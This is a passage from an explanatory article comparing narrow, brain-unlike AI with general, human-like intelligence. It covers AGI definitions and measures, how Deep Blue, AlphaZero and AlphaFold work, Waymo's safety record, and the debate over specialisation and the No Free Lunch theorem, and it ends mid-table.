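# Narrow and Non-Brain-Like AI versus Human-Like General Intelligence: Which Comes First, and What It Could Do

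## What counts as narrow, general and human-like

Some AI systems do one job, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein, better than any person. Others take on almost any task a user can describe, with uneven results. Some neuroscientists and AI researchers also hope to build machines that work the way the human brain does, or even to copy a brain into software. People have long tried to forecast which of these will become highly capable first. They usually compare narrow AI built on principles unlike the brain's with a general intelligence modelled on human cognition.

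Which kind of AI comes first matters for planning, because a society that expects superhuman specialists needs to prepare for different things than one that expects an artificial mind with a person's range of abilities. But the usual comparison conflates how broad a system is with how it works inside, and it doesn't define what counts as coming first.

### Basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, and passes a result to the next layer. The weights determine what the network does, and a large network has billions of them.

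Training sets the network's weights. In the simplest case, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, so developers often have to test a network to find out what it can do.

Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards instead of right answers. The system tries something and receives a score, for example for winning a game or writing a computer program that runs correctly. Training then makes the choices that led to high scores more likely.

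A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a vast amount of writing, mostly by people. Further training, including reinforcement learning, turns it into an assistant that can answer questions, write software or operate a computer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models. Nearly all such models use a network design called the transformer.

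Search is another relevant method, and it doesn't require a neural network. It finds a good action or answer by generating many candidates and evaluating them, as a chess program does when it works through possible moves and replies.

### Breadth and resemblance

How broad a system is and how closely it resembles the brain are separate questions, but the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) mixed them from the start. The term first appeared in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that can reason with general knowledge. Complexity and speed are properties of the machinery, but very different machinery might also be able to reason with general knowledge.

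A narrow system is an AI for one task or a closely related family of tasks. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that handles many unrelated tasks. Most writers use "AGI" to mean AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ and some researchers doubt that even humans count as "general".

Resemblance to the brain comes in degrees. A brain emulation would be a computer model that reproduces a brain's components and causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail. A brain-inspired system borrows a principle from neuroscience without copying any particular brain. Neural networks are weakly brain-inspired, because the idea of simple connected units came from nerve cells but much of the later engineering did not. Other systems resemble the brain only in their results. For example, a chess engine that checks millions of positions a second may choose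 the same move as a grandmaster who considers a handful.

A system can learn human-like behaviour from human text without having human-like machinery. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes an experiment in which people chatted for five minutes with another person and with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, then guessed which was human. They chose the model as the human 73% of the time. Yet leading models of that period also miscounted the r's in "strawberry", a mistake few people would make. The article describes these models as "more wheel than human leg", meaning that they can achieve similar results by different means.

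| System | Breadth | Resemblance to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess engine | Narrow: one game | Results only; it relies on search, with a small neural network to score positions |
| AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's 3D structure from its amino acid sequence | Narrow: one family of tasks | A weakly borrowed principle (a neural network) |
| A large language model | General-purpose | A weakly borrowed principle, plus human-like behaviour learned from human text |
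| A human brain emulation (none exists) | As general as the person copied, if it worked | A copy |

Stockfish is clearly narrow and unlike the brain, while a brain emulation would be clearly general and human-like. Today's leading AI systems, large language models, fit neither category. They are too broad to count as narrow, and nobody copied them from the brain. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that the success of transformers without human-like learning suggests that AGI need not use the brain's processes. But these models are more human-like than Stockfish, because their training data is largely a record of human thought. Someone could therefore be right that AI unlike the brain would come first but wrong that it would be narrow, so evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the other.

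### What it would mean to outpace

To outpace can mean to arrive earlier, to reach a higher level, or to have more effect on the world. These can come apart.

A claim about which kind of AI comes first needs to state what counts as arrival. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no machine could hold a sensible conversation, so narrow AI clearly came first in chess. The order is less obvious for more consequential abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of strategically important AI, including one that could engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that could run a sophisticated cyber campaign against critical infrastructure. According to the paper, some such systems could come before AGI and some after it.

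Level means how well one side performs compared with the other on a task both attempt. A specialist system can reach a given level first and later lose its lead if a general-purpose model catches up on that task. It can also keep its lead on one task permanently while falling behind on everything else.

A technology's effect on the world depends on much besides its ability. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which generates billions in economic value but is not generally intelligent. Conversely, law, custom or cost may keep a system from doing a job it is able to do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, report that researchers who study general-purpose technologies think a technology must be more than general to bring about broad social change. It must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to complementary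 inventions.

### The levels-of-AGI grid

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew six principles for defining AGI from nine existing definitions. A definition should concern what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. It should cover both generality and performance. It should require cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but no physical tasks. A system should qualify if it can do the required tasks, even if it has not been deployed. The test tasks should be ones that people value, and the definition should set out stages towards AGI rather than a single endpoint.

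The result is a grid with performance on one axis and breadth on the other. The entries in the general column date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
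| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of people fluent in English. A general system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks, though it may reach a higher level on some. In 2023 Morris and colleagues judged language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them Emerging overall. They also distinguish between what a system can do at its best and what users get out of it. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, but it might have been only Competent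 when ordinary people used it, since writing good prompts was hard.

The 2023 grid shows narrow systems ahead at every level above the first, partly because of how the grid works. Reaching a level on one task is easier than reaching it on most tasks, and any system that was Competent at most tasks would already be Competent at many single ones. (The grid lists language models among the Competent narrow systems, for the few tasks they did well at the time.) The head start of narrow systems is therefore not very surprising, and by itself it is little evidence of how long a general system would take to reach the same level.

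The grid also has no agreed list of tasks. Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark and did not specify what share of tasks a general system must pass, though they expected it to be very high and probably below 100%. The grid divides breadth into only two categories, narrow and general, so AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, shogi and Go, sits in the same cell as Stockfish, which plays only chess. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this either-or treatment and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

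The paper rates autonomy on a separate scale, from AI as a tool under full human control to AI as an agent that acts by itself. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible but doesn't require it, so a developer could build an AGI and still deploy it as a tool.

### The ten-ability test

Hendrycks and colleagues, a large group led from the Center for AI Safety, wanted a numerical measure of AGI. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they base their account of those abilities on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. The theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests, divides intelligence into broad abilities and each of those into narrower ones. Psychologists developed it through decades of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend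 to do well or badly.

The test covers ten broad abilities worth ten points each, and each is divided into smaller tasks. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has two points for deduction, four for induction, two for working out what other people believe, one for planning and one for adaptation. A typical adaptation task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting test, in which the person or machine must discover a hidden sorting rule only by being told "right" or "wrong". The overall test has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system against the task descriptions, using whatever good tests exist at the time.

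| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

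GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's total but still scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of profile "jagged". Hendrycks and colleagues add that developers often hide a model's weakness by relying on one of its strengths. For instance, developers have a model reread a very long text at every step because it cannot remember the text from one day to the next.

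How much the zero should count is debatable. The published total is a plain average, so strength in mathematics can make up for having no memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead combines the results of a range of averages, some of which fall sharply when any score is low. GPT-5 scores about 24% on that measure. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and then takes a root, so a single zero would make the total zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a high total could mislead by hiding a serious weakness, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside it.

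The test has one advantage over looser definitions. Its ten abilities come from a theory older than the present dispute, so, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, a system cannot pass by excelling at a favourable subset. The same paper adds that the test requires a system to cover ten domains but not to cope with conditions unlike any in its training, which is a different ability.

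Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier measures, including the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, miss parts of human cognition and lack solid human comparisons. Their alternative also has ten faculties, including self-monitoring and social understanding. It would rank each system against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using private tasks that the system has never seen. So far they have illustrated it only with hypothetical systems. The meaning of "human-level" depends on which people a system is compared with. Morris and colleagues use people skilled at each task, while a person would need to have mastered all ten areas to score 100% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

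None of these measures depends on how closely a system resembles a brain. The test of Hendrycks and colleagues draws on human cognition only to choose which abilities to measure. A machine loses points for each of those abilities it lacks, however it works inside, and gains none for abilities that people lack. AlphaFold would score close to zero, so a low score is poor evidence that a system will have little effect on the world.

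The published scores are also old. As of August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the Hendrycks paper, also co-wrote *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which forecasts a 50% chance of a score of 95 or more by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "I do think we're there." Neither specified a definition. On the grid of Morris and colleagues, Huang's claim would most naturally mean that Astra matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, and on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues it would mean a score of 100%. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the public evidence with the tests that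 researchers have proposed, and found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. Astra did very well on some of the proposed tests, including ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. It scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between steps. ARC Prize, which runs that benchmark, warns against treating even a perfect result as proof of AGI, and nobody had tested Astra directly on several other proposed dimensions.

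## How narrow systems surpass people

Chess was an early test of whether a machine needs to think like a person to beat one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, calculated that a player would have to check about 10^120 games to play perfectly by exhaustive search. That is more than the number of atoms in the known universe, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, so a program has to look only some way ahead, score the positions it reaches and work backwards to a move.

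Most chess programs have worked backwards with a rule called minimax. The program assumes that it will choose the move with the best outcome for itself and that the opponent will choose the reply with the worst outcome for the program. Suppose move B allows two replies, which leave the program with scores of +1 and 0. B is worth 0 because the opponent will pick the second reply. If the program then looks at move A and finds a reply that leaves it at −5, A is worth −5 at most, so the program can drop A without checking the other replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves a great deal of computation without changing the result.

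### From human reasoning to large-scale search

Pruning alone doesn't make chess small enough to search completely. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described two ways to reduce the search further. A "Type A" program examines every line to a fixed depth. A "Type B" program follows only the lines that look promising, which is closer to what a grandmaster does.

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were studying human problem-solving as well as chess, designed their chess program, NSS, to search selectively. *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958) describes the program. NSS used rules of thumb from well-known chess strategy to reduce the number of moves it explored, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning*. In 1957 Simon said that a computer would be world champion within ten years, according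 to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, but it took forty years.

For a chess program to select moves as a human does, somebody has to write down how a grandmaster knows which moves to ignore. If the rules are slightly wrong, the program can throw away the best move before examining it. Faster computers let programs rely less on such rules. At the 1980 computer world championship, Belle, a machine with special chess hardware for deep search, tied with Chaos, one of the last selective programs, and then beat it convincingly in a play-off. *Computer Chess and Search* treats that result as perhaps the best evidence up to then for deeper search, though it was only one play-off.

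In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. It was the first computer to defeat a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time controls, as IBM's *Deep Blue* records. Its designers explain how it worked in Campbell, Hoane and Hsu's *Deep Blue* (2001). One processor searched the first few moves ahead and handed the resulting positions to other processors, which searched a little further and passed their own positions on to 480 specialised chess chips. In searches longer than a minute, the whole machine averaged 126 million positions a second during the match. (IBM's better-known figure of 200 million is close to what it reached in quiet positions.)

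Speed was only part of why Deep Blue beat Kasparov in their rematch. After Deep Blue lost to him 4 to 2 in 1996, the team more than doubled the number of chips, but they thought the search was good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation function, the formula that scores a position. It grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000, covering things like king safety and trapped pieces. Some of the new features addressed specific weaknesses seen in the games against Kasparov and in practice against grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

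Deep Blue's search was also partly selective. Campbell and colleagues knew that strong players calculate some lines much further than any uniform search could reach. They had the machine check all lines to a minimum depth, about 12 single moves in a three-minute search, to guard against simple mistakes. It then followed forcing sequences of threats and replies well beyond that depth. Selection therefore supplemented a nearly exhaustive search, and the machine needed no general account of how grandmasters think. The computer scientist Rich Sutton later concluded from such cases that, more generally, methods that use more computing power tend to win.

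### How AlphaZero learns a game

People still had to supply Deep Blue's chess knowledge, but AlphaZero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero's neural network and search improve each other.

The network takes in the current board, the preceding seven positions and details such as castling rights. It outputs a probability for every possible move, which is a guess about which moves deserve attention, and an estimate of the game's result, from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

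The search uses these outputs to build a tree of possible continuations. It runs many simulations, each of which starts at the current position and follows a path of moves down the tree. At every position on the path, the program chooses the move with the highest value of

**Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N_move)**

The symbols have these meanings:

- Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is.
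- P is the probability that the network gives the move.
- N_move is how many times the search has already tried the move from this position.
- N_total is how many times it has tried all the moves from this position put together.
- c is a number that the designers choose. A larger c makes the search explore more.

Q favours moves that have gone well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the network rates as plausible but the search has rarely tried. Each visit to a move increases 1 + N_move, so that move's bonus shrinks.

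Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position with three legal moves, and c is 1. The square root of N_total is then 10.

| Move | Q | P | N_move | Bonus | Q + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 80 | 1 × 0.60 × 10 / 81 = 0.07 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 19 | 1 × 0.30 × 10 / 20 = 0.15 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 × 0.10 × 10 / 2 = 0.50 | **0.55** |

The program tries C next because one visit is too few to rule it out, even though C has the worst average and the network rated it unlikely to be good. If this simulation returns a value of −0.35, C's average falls to −0.15 and its total to about 0.19, and the search goes back to A. If it returns +0.75, C's average rises to 0.40 and its total to about 0.74, so the program keeps exploring C, which may be a strong move that the network underrated.

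A simulation ends when it reaches a position that is new to the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program passes the value back up the path, updating Q and the visit counts. It flips the value's sign at each step, because what is good for one player is bad for the other. During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move. The search then gives each move a probability equal to its share of the visits. If A gets 600 of the 800 visits, for example, its probability is 0.75.

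AlphaZero then plays whole games against itself, choosing moves for both sides according to those probabilities. A little random noise keeps it from playing the same games over and over. When a game ends, the rules give the true result, z. Training adjusts the network to reduce an error of the form

**(z − v)² − Σ π log p**

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here v is the value the network predicted, p stands for its move probabilities and π for those of the search, and the sum runs over all the moves. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training pushes v upwards. The second part is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's.

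This works because looking ahead usually gives a better judgement than a first impression. The network learns to guess immediately what the search took 800 simulations to find. The next search starts from those better guesses and finds even better moves. Because its opponent is always as strong as it is, AlphaZero also never runs out of games hard enough to learn from.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook the leading program, Stockfish, after four hours of training, but it fit a great deal of practice into that time. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors just to generate games, and the full nine-hour chess run produced 44 million of them. A person playing ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000.

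The researchers then matched the trained systems against the strongest programs they had, at one minute a move.

| Game (100 games each) | Opponent | AlphaZero won | Drawn | AlphaZero lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind system | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero made up for the difference by concentrating on the most promising lines, which Silver and colleagues call "arguably a more 'human-like' approach". The selectivity that Newell, Shaw and Simon had wanted proved useful once a machine could learn it from experience. A neural network sometimes misjudges a position badly, and minimax can carry one such error through to the final choice. AlphaZero averages its evaluations of many positions,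 so the errors tend to cancel out.

The chess match was an imperfect test because Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, and a fixed minute per move kept it from benefiting from its time management. DeepMind addressed these weaknesses in 2018 with a 1,000-game match under conditions closer to those of a computer championship. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, a smaller margin than the first match suggested, but still evidence that it was the stronger player.

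DeepMind used almost the same training method for each of AlphaZero's three games, but it trained a separate network for each one, and the network that mastered chess could not play shogi. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong. This is true of the training method, but not of any single network.

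### How AlphaFold learns from scientific data

AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape into which a protein's chain of amino acids folds. The shape does much to determine what the protein does in the body, and finding it in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold could not learn by self-play because protein folding, unlike chess, has no simple rulebook that lets a computer check quickly whether an answer is right. It learned instead from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists had been depositing the structures they measured for about fifty years. The archive held some 170,000 structures when DeepMind trained the version that made AlphaFold famous.

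The input is the protein's sequence of amino acids. The program first searches genetic databases for similar sequences from other organisms and lines them up, because the differences between them give clues about the protein's shape. Suppose the 12th and 80th amino acids attract each other in the folded protein because one carries a positive charge and the other a negative one. A mutation that reverses the first charge would weaken the fold, unless another mutation reverses the second. Organisms in which only one charge has reversed will tend to die out. So when two positions change together across many species, they are probably close together in the folded protein.

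AlphaFold's network refines information about the aligned sequences alongside a table with an entry for every pair of positions in the chain. A second part of the network turns the result into a position in space for each amino acid. The program repeats this process several times, feeding its answer back in each time. It outputs coordinates for the protein's atoms and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid, which shows biologists which parts of the prediction to trust. In training, the error depends mainly on how far the predicted atoms lie from those in the measured structure.

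A system that learns from published answers might just memorise them, so the best evidence comes from a blind test. Every two years, the organisers of the CASP competition collect protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Competitors see only the amino-acid sequences, and independent assessors compare their predictions with the measured structures. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100 on a measure of how many amino acids lie close to their true positions. Scientists in the field regard a score of about 90 as comparable with laboratory results. In *Nature* in 2021, John Jumper and colleagues reported that AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), while the next best method's was 2.8.

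AlphaFold surpassed people in the sense that it worked out protein structures to a precision they could previously reach only with slow and expensive equipment. No person competed against it, since nobody can work out a structure this precisely by looking at the protein's sequence.

DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of predicted protein structures in 2021 and expanded it the next year to more than 200 million, covering nearly all catalogued proteins. Biologists now use the predictions as starting points. One group combined them with electron-microscope images to model most of the nuclear pore, a huge assembly that controls what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus. Jumper and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on the predictions. A prediction usually shows a single still shape, but many proteins move or have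 stretches with no fixed shape. Researchers still need experiments to confirm important details, such as exactly how a drug fits a protein.

### Three conditions for narrow success

AlphaZero and AlphaFold learned in very different ways, but their tasks have a few things in common.

Both had a clear score. The rules of chess determine who won, and comparing a predicted structure with a measured one gives the prediction's error. A computer can calculate either score without human judgment, and each score measures something close to what the developers wanted.

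Both could also get an enormous amount of practice. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without consequence, because a computer that knows the rules of chess can simulate the game perfectly. Deep Blue also relied on simulation when it tried out moves inside the machine. AlphaFold had no such simulator and depended on abundant data instead. DeepMind could get that data cheaply only because thousands of biologists had already done the expensive work of producing it.

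Finally, both tasks were stable. Bishops move the same way in training and in a championship, and the physics of folding doesn't change when a biologist submits a new protein. What the system learned therefore still applies. But even in a stable game, an opponent can create situations that training rarely covered, and people have beaten very strong Go programs that way.

None of these conditions requires human-like thinking. But the list is weak evidence because it comes from two famous successes, and failed projects may have met the same conditions, so it helps to look at a single-purpose technology that struggled.

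### Self-driving cars as a test

Google began its self-driving car project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could experience the technology. In 2016 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised that one of his cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which did not happen. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and reached San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US car insurers fund.)

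Waymo has since grown fast. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that by late September 2026 it ran more than 4,000 robotaxis in 15 US cities. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a month later it was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas. The cars can still drive themselves only under certain conditions, and IIHS notes that no existing car can do so under all conditions.

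Within those limits, the safety record is good. Waymo has published data on 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. IIHS independently studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

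| Area | Injury crashes compared with human drivers (Waymo, to June 2026) | Police-reportable crashes compared with human drivers (IIHS, 2021–2024) |
|---|---|---|
| All areas studied | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more (small sample) |
| Atlanta | 87% fewer | Not studied |

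The columns count different kinds of crash, so their figures can differ. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Both comparisons use an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and an alert driver would be harder to beat. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways.

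The three conditions help to explain why this took so long. Crashes provide a rough score for driving, but serious ones are rare. In Waymo's data, human drivers have one about every 5 million miles, so a small test fleet could drive for years without showing whether it was safer than people. Crash counts also miss some dangerous behaviour. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several drove into an active construction zone. Waymo pointed out that the recent construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but the state called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

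Trials on real roads are also dangerous, because a car that learns by crashing can kill someone. Simulated trials avoid that danger, but they are only as good as the simulator's model of how other drivers and pedestrians behave. Waymo now has abundant data, though it had to put cars on the road to collect much of it.

Driving differs from chess most in that its conditions are less stable. Roadworks change the lanes overnight, and a police officer can overrule a traffic light. Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over manual traffic control. The second followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless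 vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Federal regulators are also investigating why the cars kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after a software update meant to fix the problem.

Factors beyond these conditions also matter. Society tolerates far fewer mistakes from a car than from a chess program, and a car company needs permits, vehicles and depots as well as good software. AlphaZero could be useful the day it beat Stockfish, while a robotaxi that drives better than most people on most streets may still not be good enough to release. The practical solution has been to narrow the task. Waymo chose particular cities and expanded from there. When closed lanes proved too difficult, it suspended freeway rides in every market and returned to freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel.

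## Whether specialists stay ahead of general models

Waymo made progress by narrowing its task, and some researchers think other AI developers should do the same. But a narrow system that reaches a given level of performance first may later lose its lead to a general-purpose model. Theorists disagree about whether breadth necessarily makes a system perform worse on individual tasks. Researchers have compared the two kinds of system directly, most often in medicine, and which performs better depends a good deal on the task and on how they grade the answers.

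### The case for specialisation

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that the strongest AI systems will be specialists. Their co-authors include Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who ran AI research at Meta for many years. They see human intelligence, which many writers treat as the model of general intelligence, as a set of specialised abilities that evolution favoured because they helped our ancestors survive. Chess feels harder to us than walking across a room, although it is much easier for a computer. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is far weaker than the best programs. On this view, people think of themselves as general because they don't notice the tasks they can't do.

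The paper also argues that a system has only so much energy and computing power, so the more tasks it has to learn, the less it can use for each. With infinitely many tasks, each would get nothing. This argument is strongest when the tasks have nothing in common. If learning to read contracts also helps a model read medical notes, the two tasks don't have to divide fixed resources between them.

Tasks can also interfere with each other, because a network that learns several tasks uses the same weights for all of them. For each task, training calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the task's error would change if each weight went up slightly. A small training step on task A then changes the error on task B by roughly

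**−η (g_A · g_B)**

Here η is the size of the step, g_A and g_B are the two gradients, and the dot means multiplying them weight by weight and adding the results. Suppose a network has only two weights, η is 0.01 and g_A is (2, 1). If g_B is (1, 1), the product is 2 + 1 = 3, so B's error falls by about 0.03 even though the network practised only A, which is called transfer. If g_B is (−1, 1), the product is −2 + 1 = −1, so B's error rises by about 0.01. This is called negative transfer, and it gives a developer a reason to train a separate system for B.

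Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning one task can help a model with related ones. They discuss models that send each query to only some of their weights, which allows different parts of the network to specialise. They expect an AI that predicts how proteins fold and also folds laundry to do worse on proteins than a protein specialist, unless it develops such specialised parts. This exception matters a lot for forecasting, because a single model with specialised parts is still a general-purpose model. Their argument may therefore be more useful for designing such models than for predicting whether separate narrow systems will beat them.

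Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold. But the methods it beat at CASP14 were also built for protein prediction, so that contest didn't compare a specialist with a general-purpose model.

The paper proposes a goal called superhuman adaptable intelligence in place of AGI. A system would meet this goal if it could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. Researchers would measure progress by how quickly a system learns something new, because nobody could list every task worth testing. Goldfeder and colleagues favour self-supervised learning and world models. Self-supervised learning trains a system to predict missing parts of its data, so people don't need to label examples. A world model lets a system predict the results of its actions, so that it can plan.

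The paper doesn't settle which tasks count as useful or offer a standard test of learning speed. Its goal is also extremely broad, because a system that could learn any human job would be general in the ordinary sense, even if each trained copy did only one job. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether "general" should describe what a system can do now or what it could learn to do.

### General or universal?

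LeCun had already argued on a podcast in December 2025 that human intelligence only looks general. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

Hassabis called a system general if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, as a Turing machine could. (A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any calculation a real computer can.) This standard is weaker than universal intelligence, which requires acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. He thought human brains and today's large AI models both come close to meeting his standard. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in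 the kinds of problem it learns from, but he thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. He argued that Carlsen may not play perfectly, but people invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are limited, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

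Both sides have a point, but neither settles the forecast. An ordinary laptop could also compute anything computable with enough time and memory, but we can't infer from that what it can learn in practice. The fraction of all possible problems that people can handle is no better a guide, because almost none of those problems would ever matter to anyone. This second objection also applies to the best-known mathematical argument for specialisation.

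### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

The No Free Lunch theorem is often summarised as "no single method works best for every problem". The original version is about search. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set of options, each of which has one of a finite number of possible scores. A "problem" is any assignment of scores to options. An algorithm examines the options one at a time, without repeats, and can use the scores it has seen so far to choose where to look next. For any two algorithms A and B, the theorem states that

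**Σ P(d | f, m, A) = Σ P(d | f, m, B)**

The sum runs over every possible problem f, d is a particular sequence of scores, and m is the number of options the algorithm has examined. So if every problem is equally likely, both algorithms have the same chance of getting any given sequence of scores, and they do equally well on average by any measure that depends only on those scores. The theorem doesn't cover how much computing each algorithm needs to decide where to look.

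For example, suppose there are three boxes, each either containing a prize (1) or empty (0), and a player may open two. There are eight possible arrangements. The table shows how often each of two strategies finds at least one prize.

| Arrangements (boxes 1, 2, 3) | Open 1, then 2 | Open 1, then 3 |
|---|---|---|
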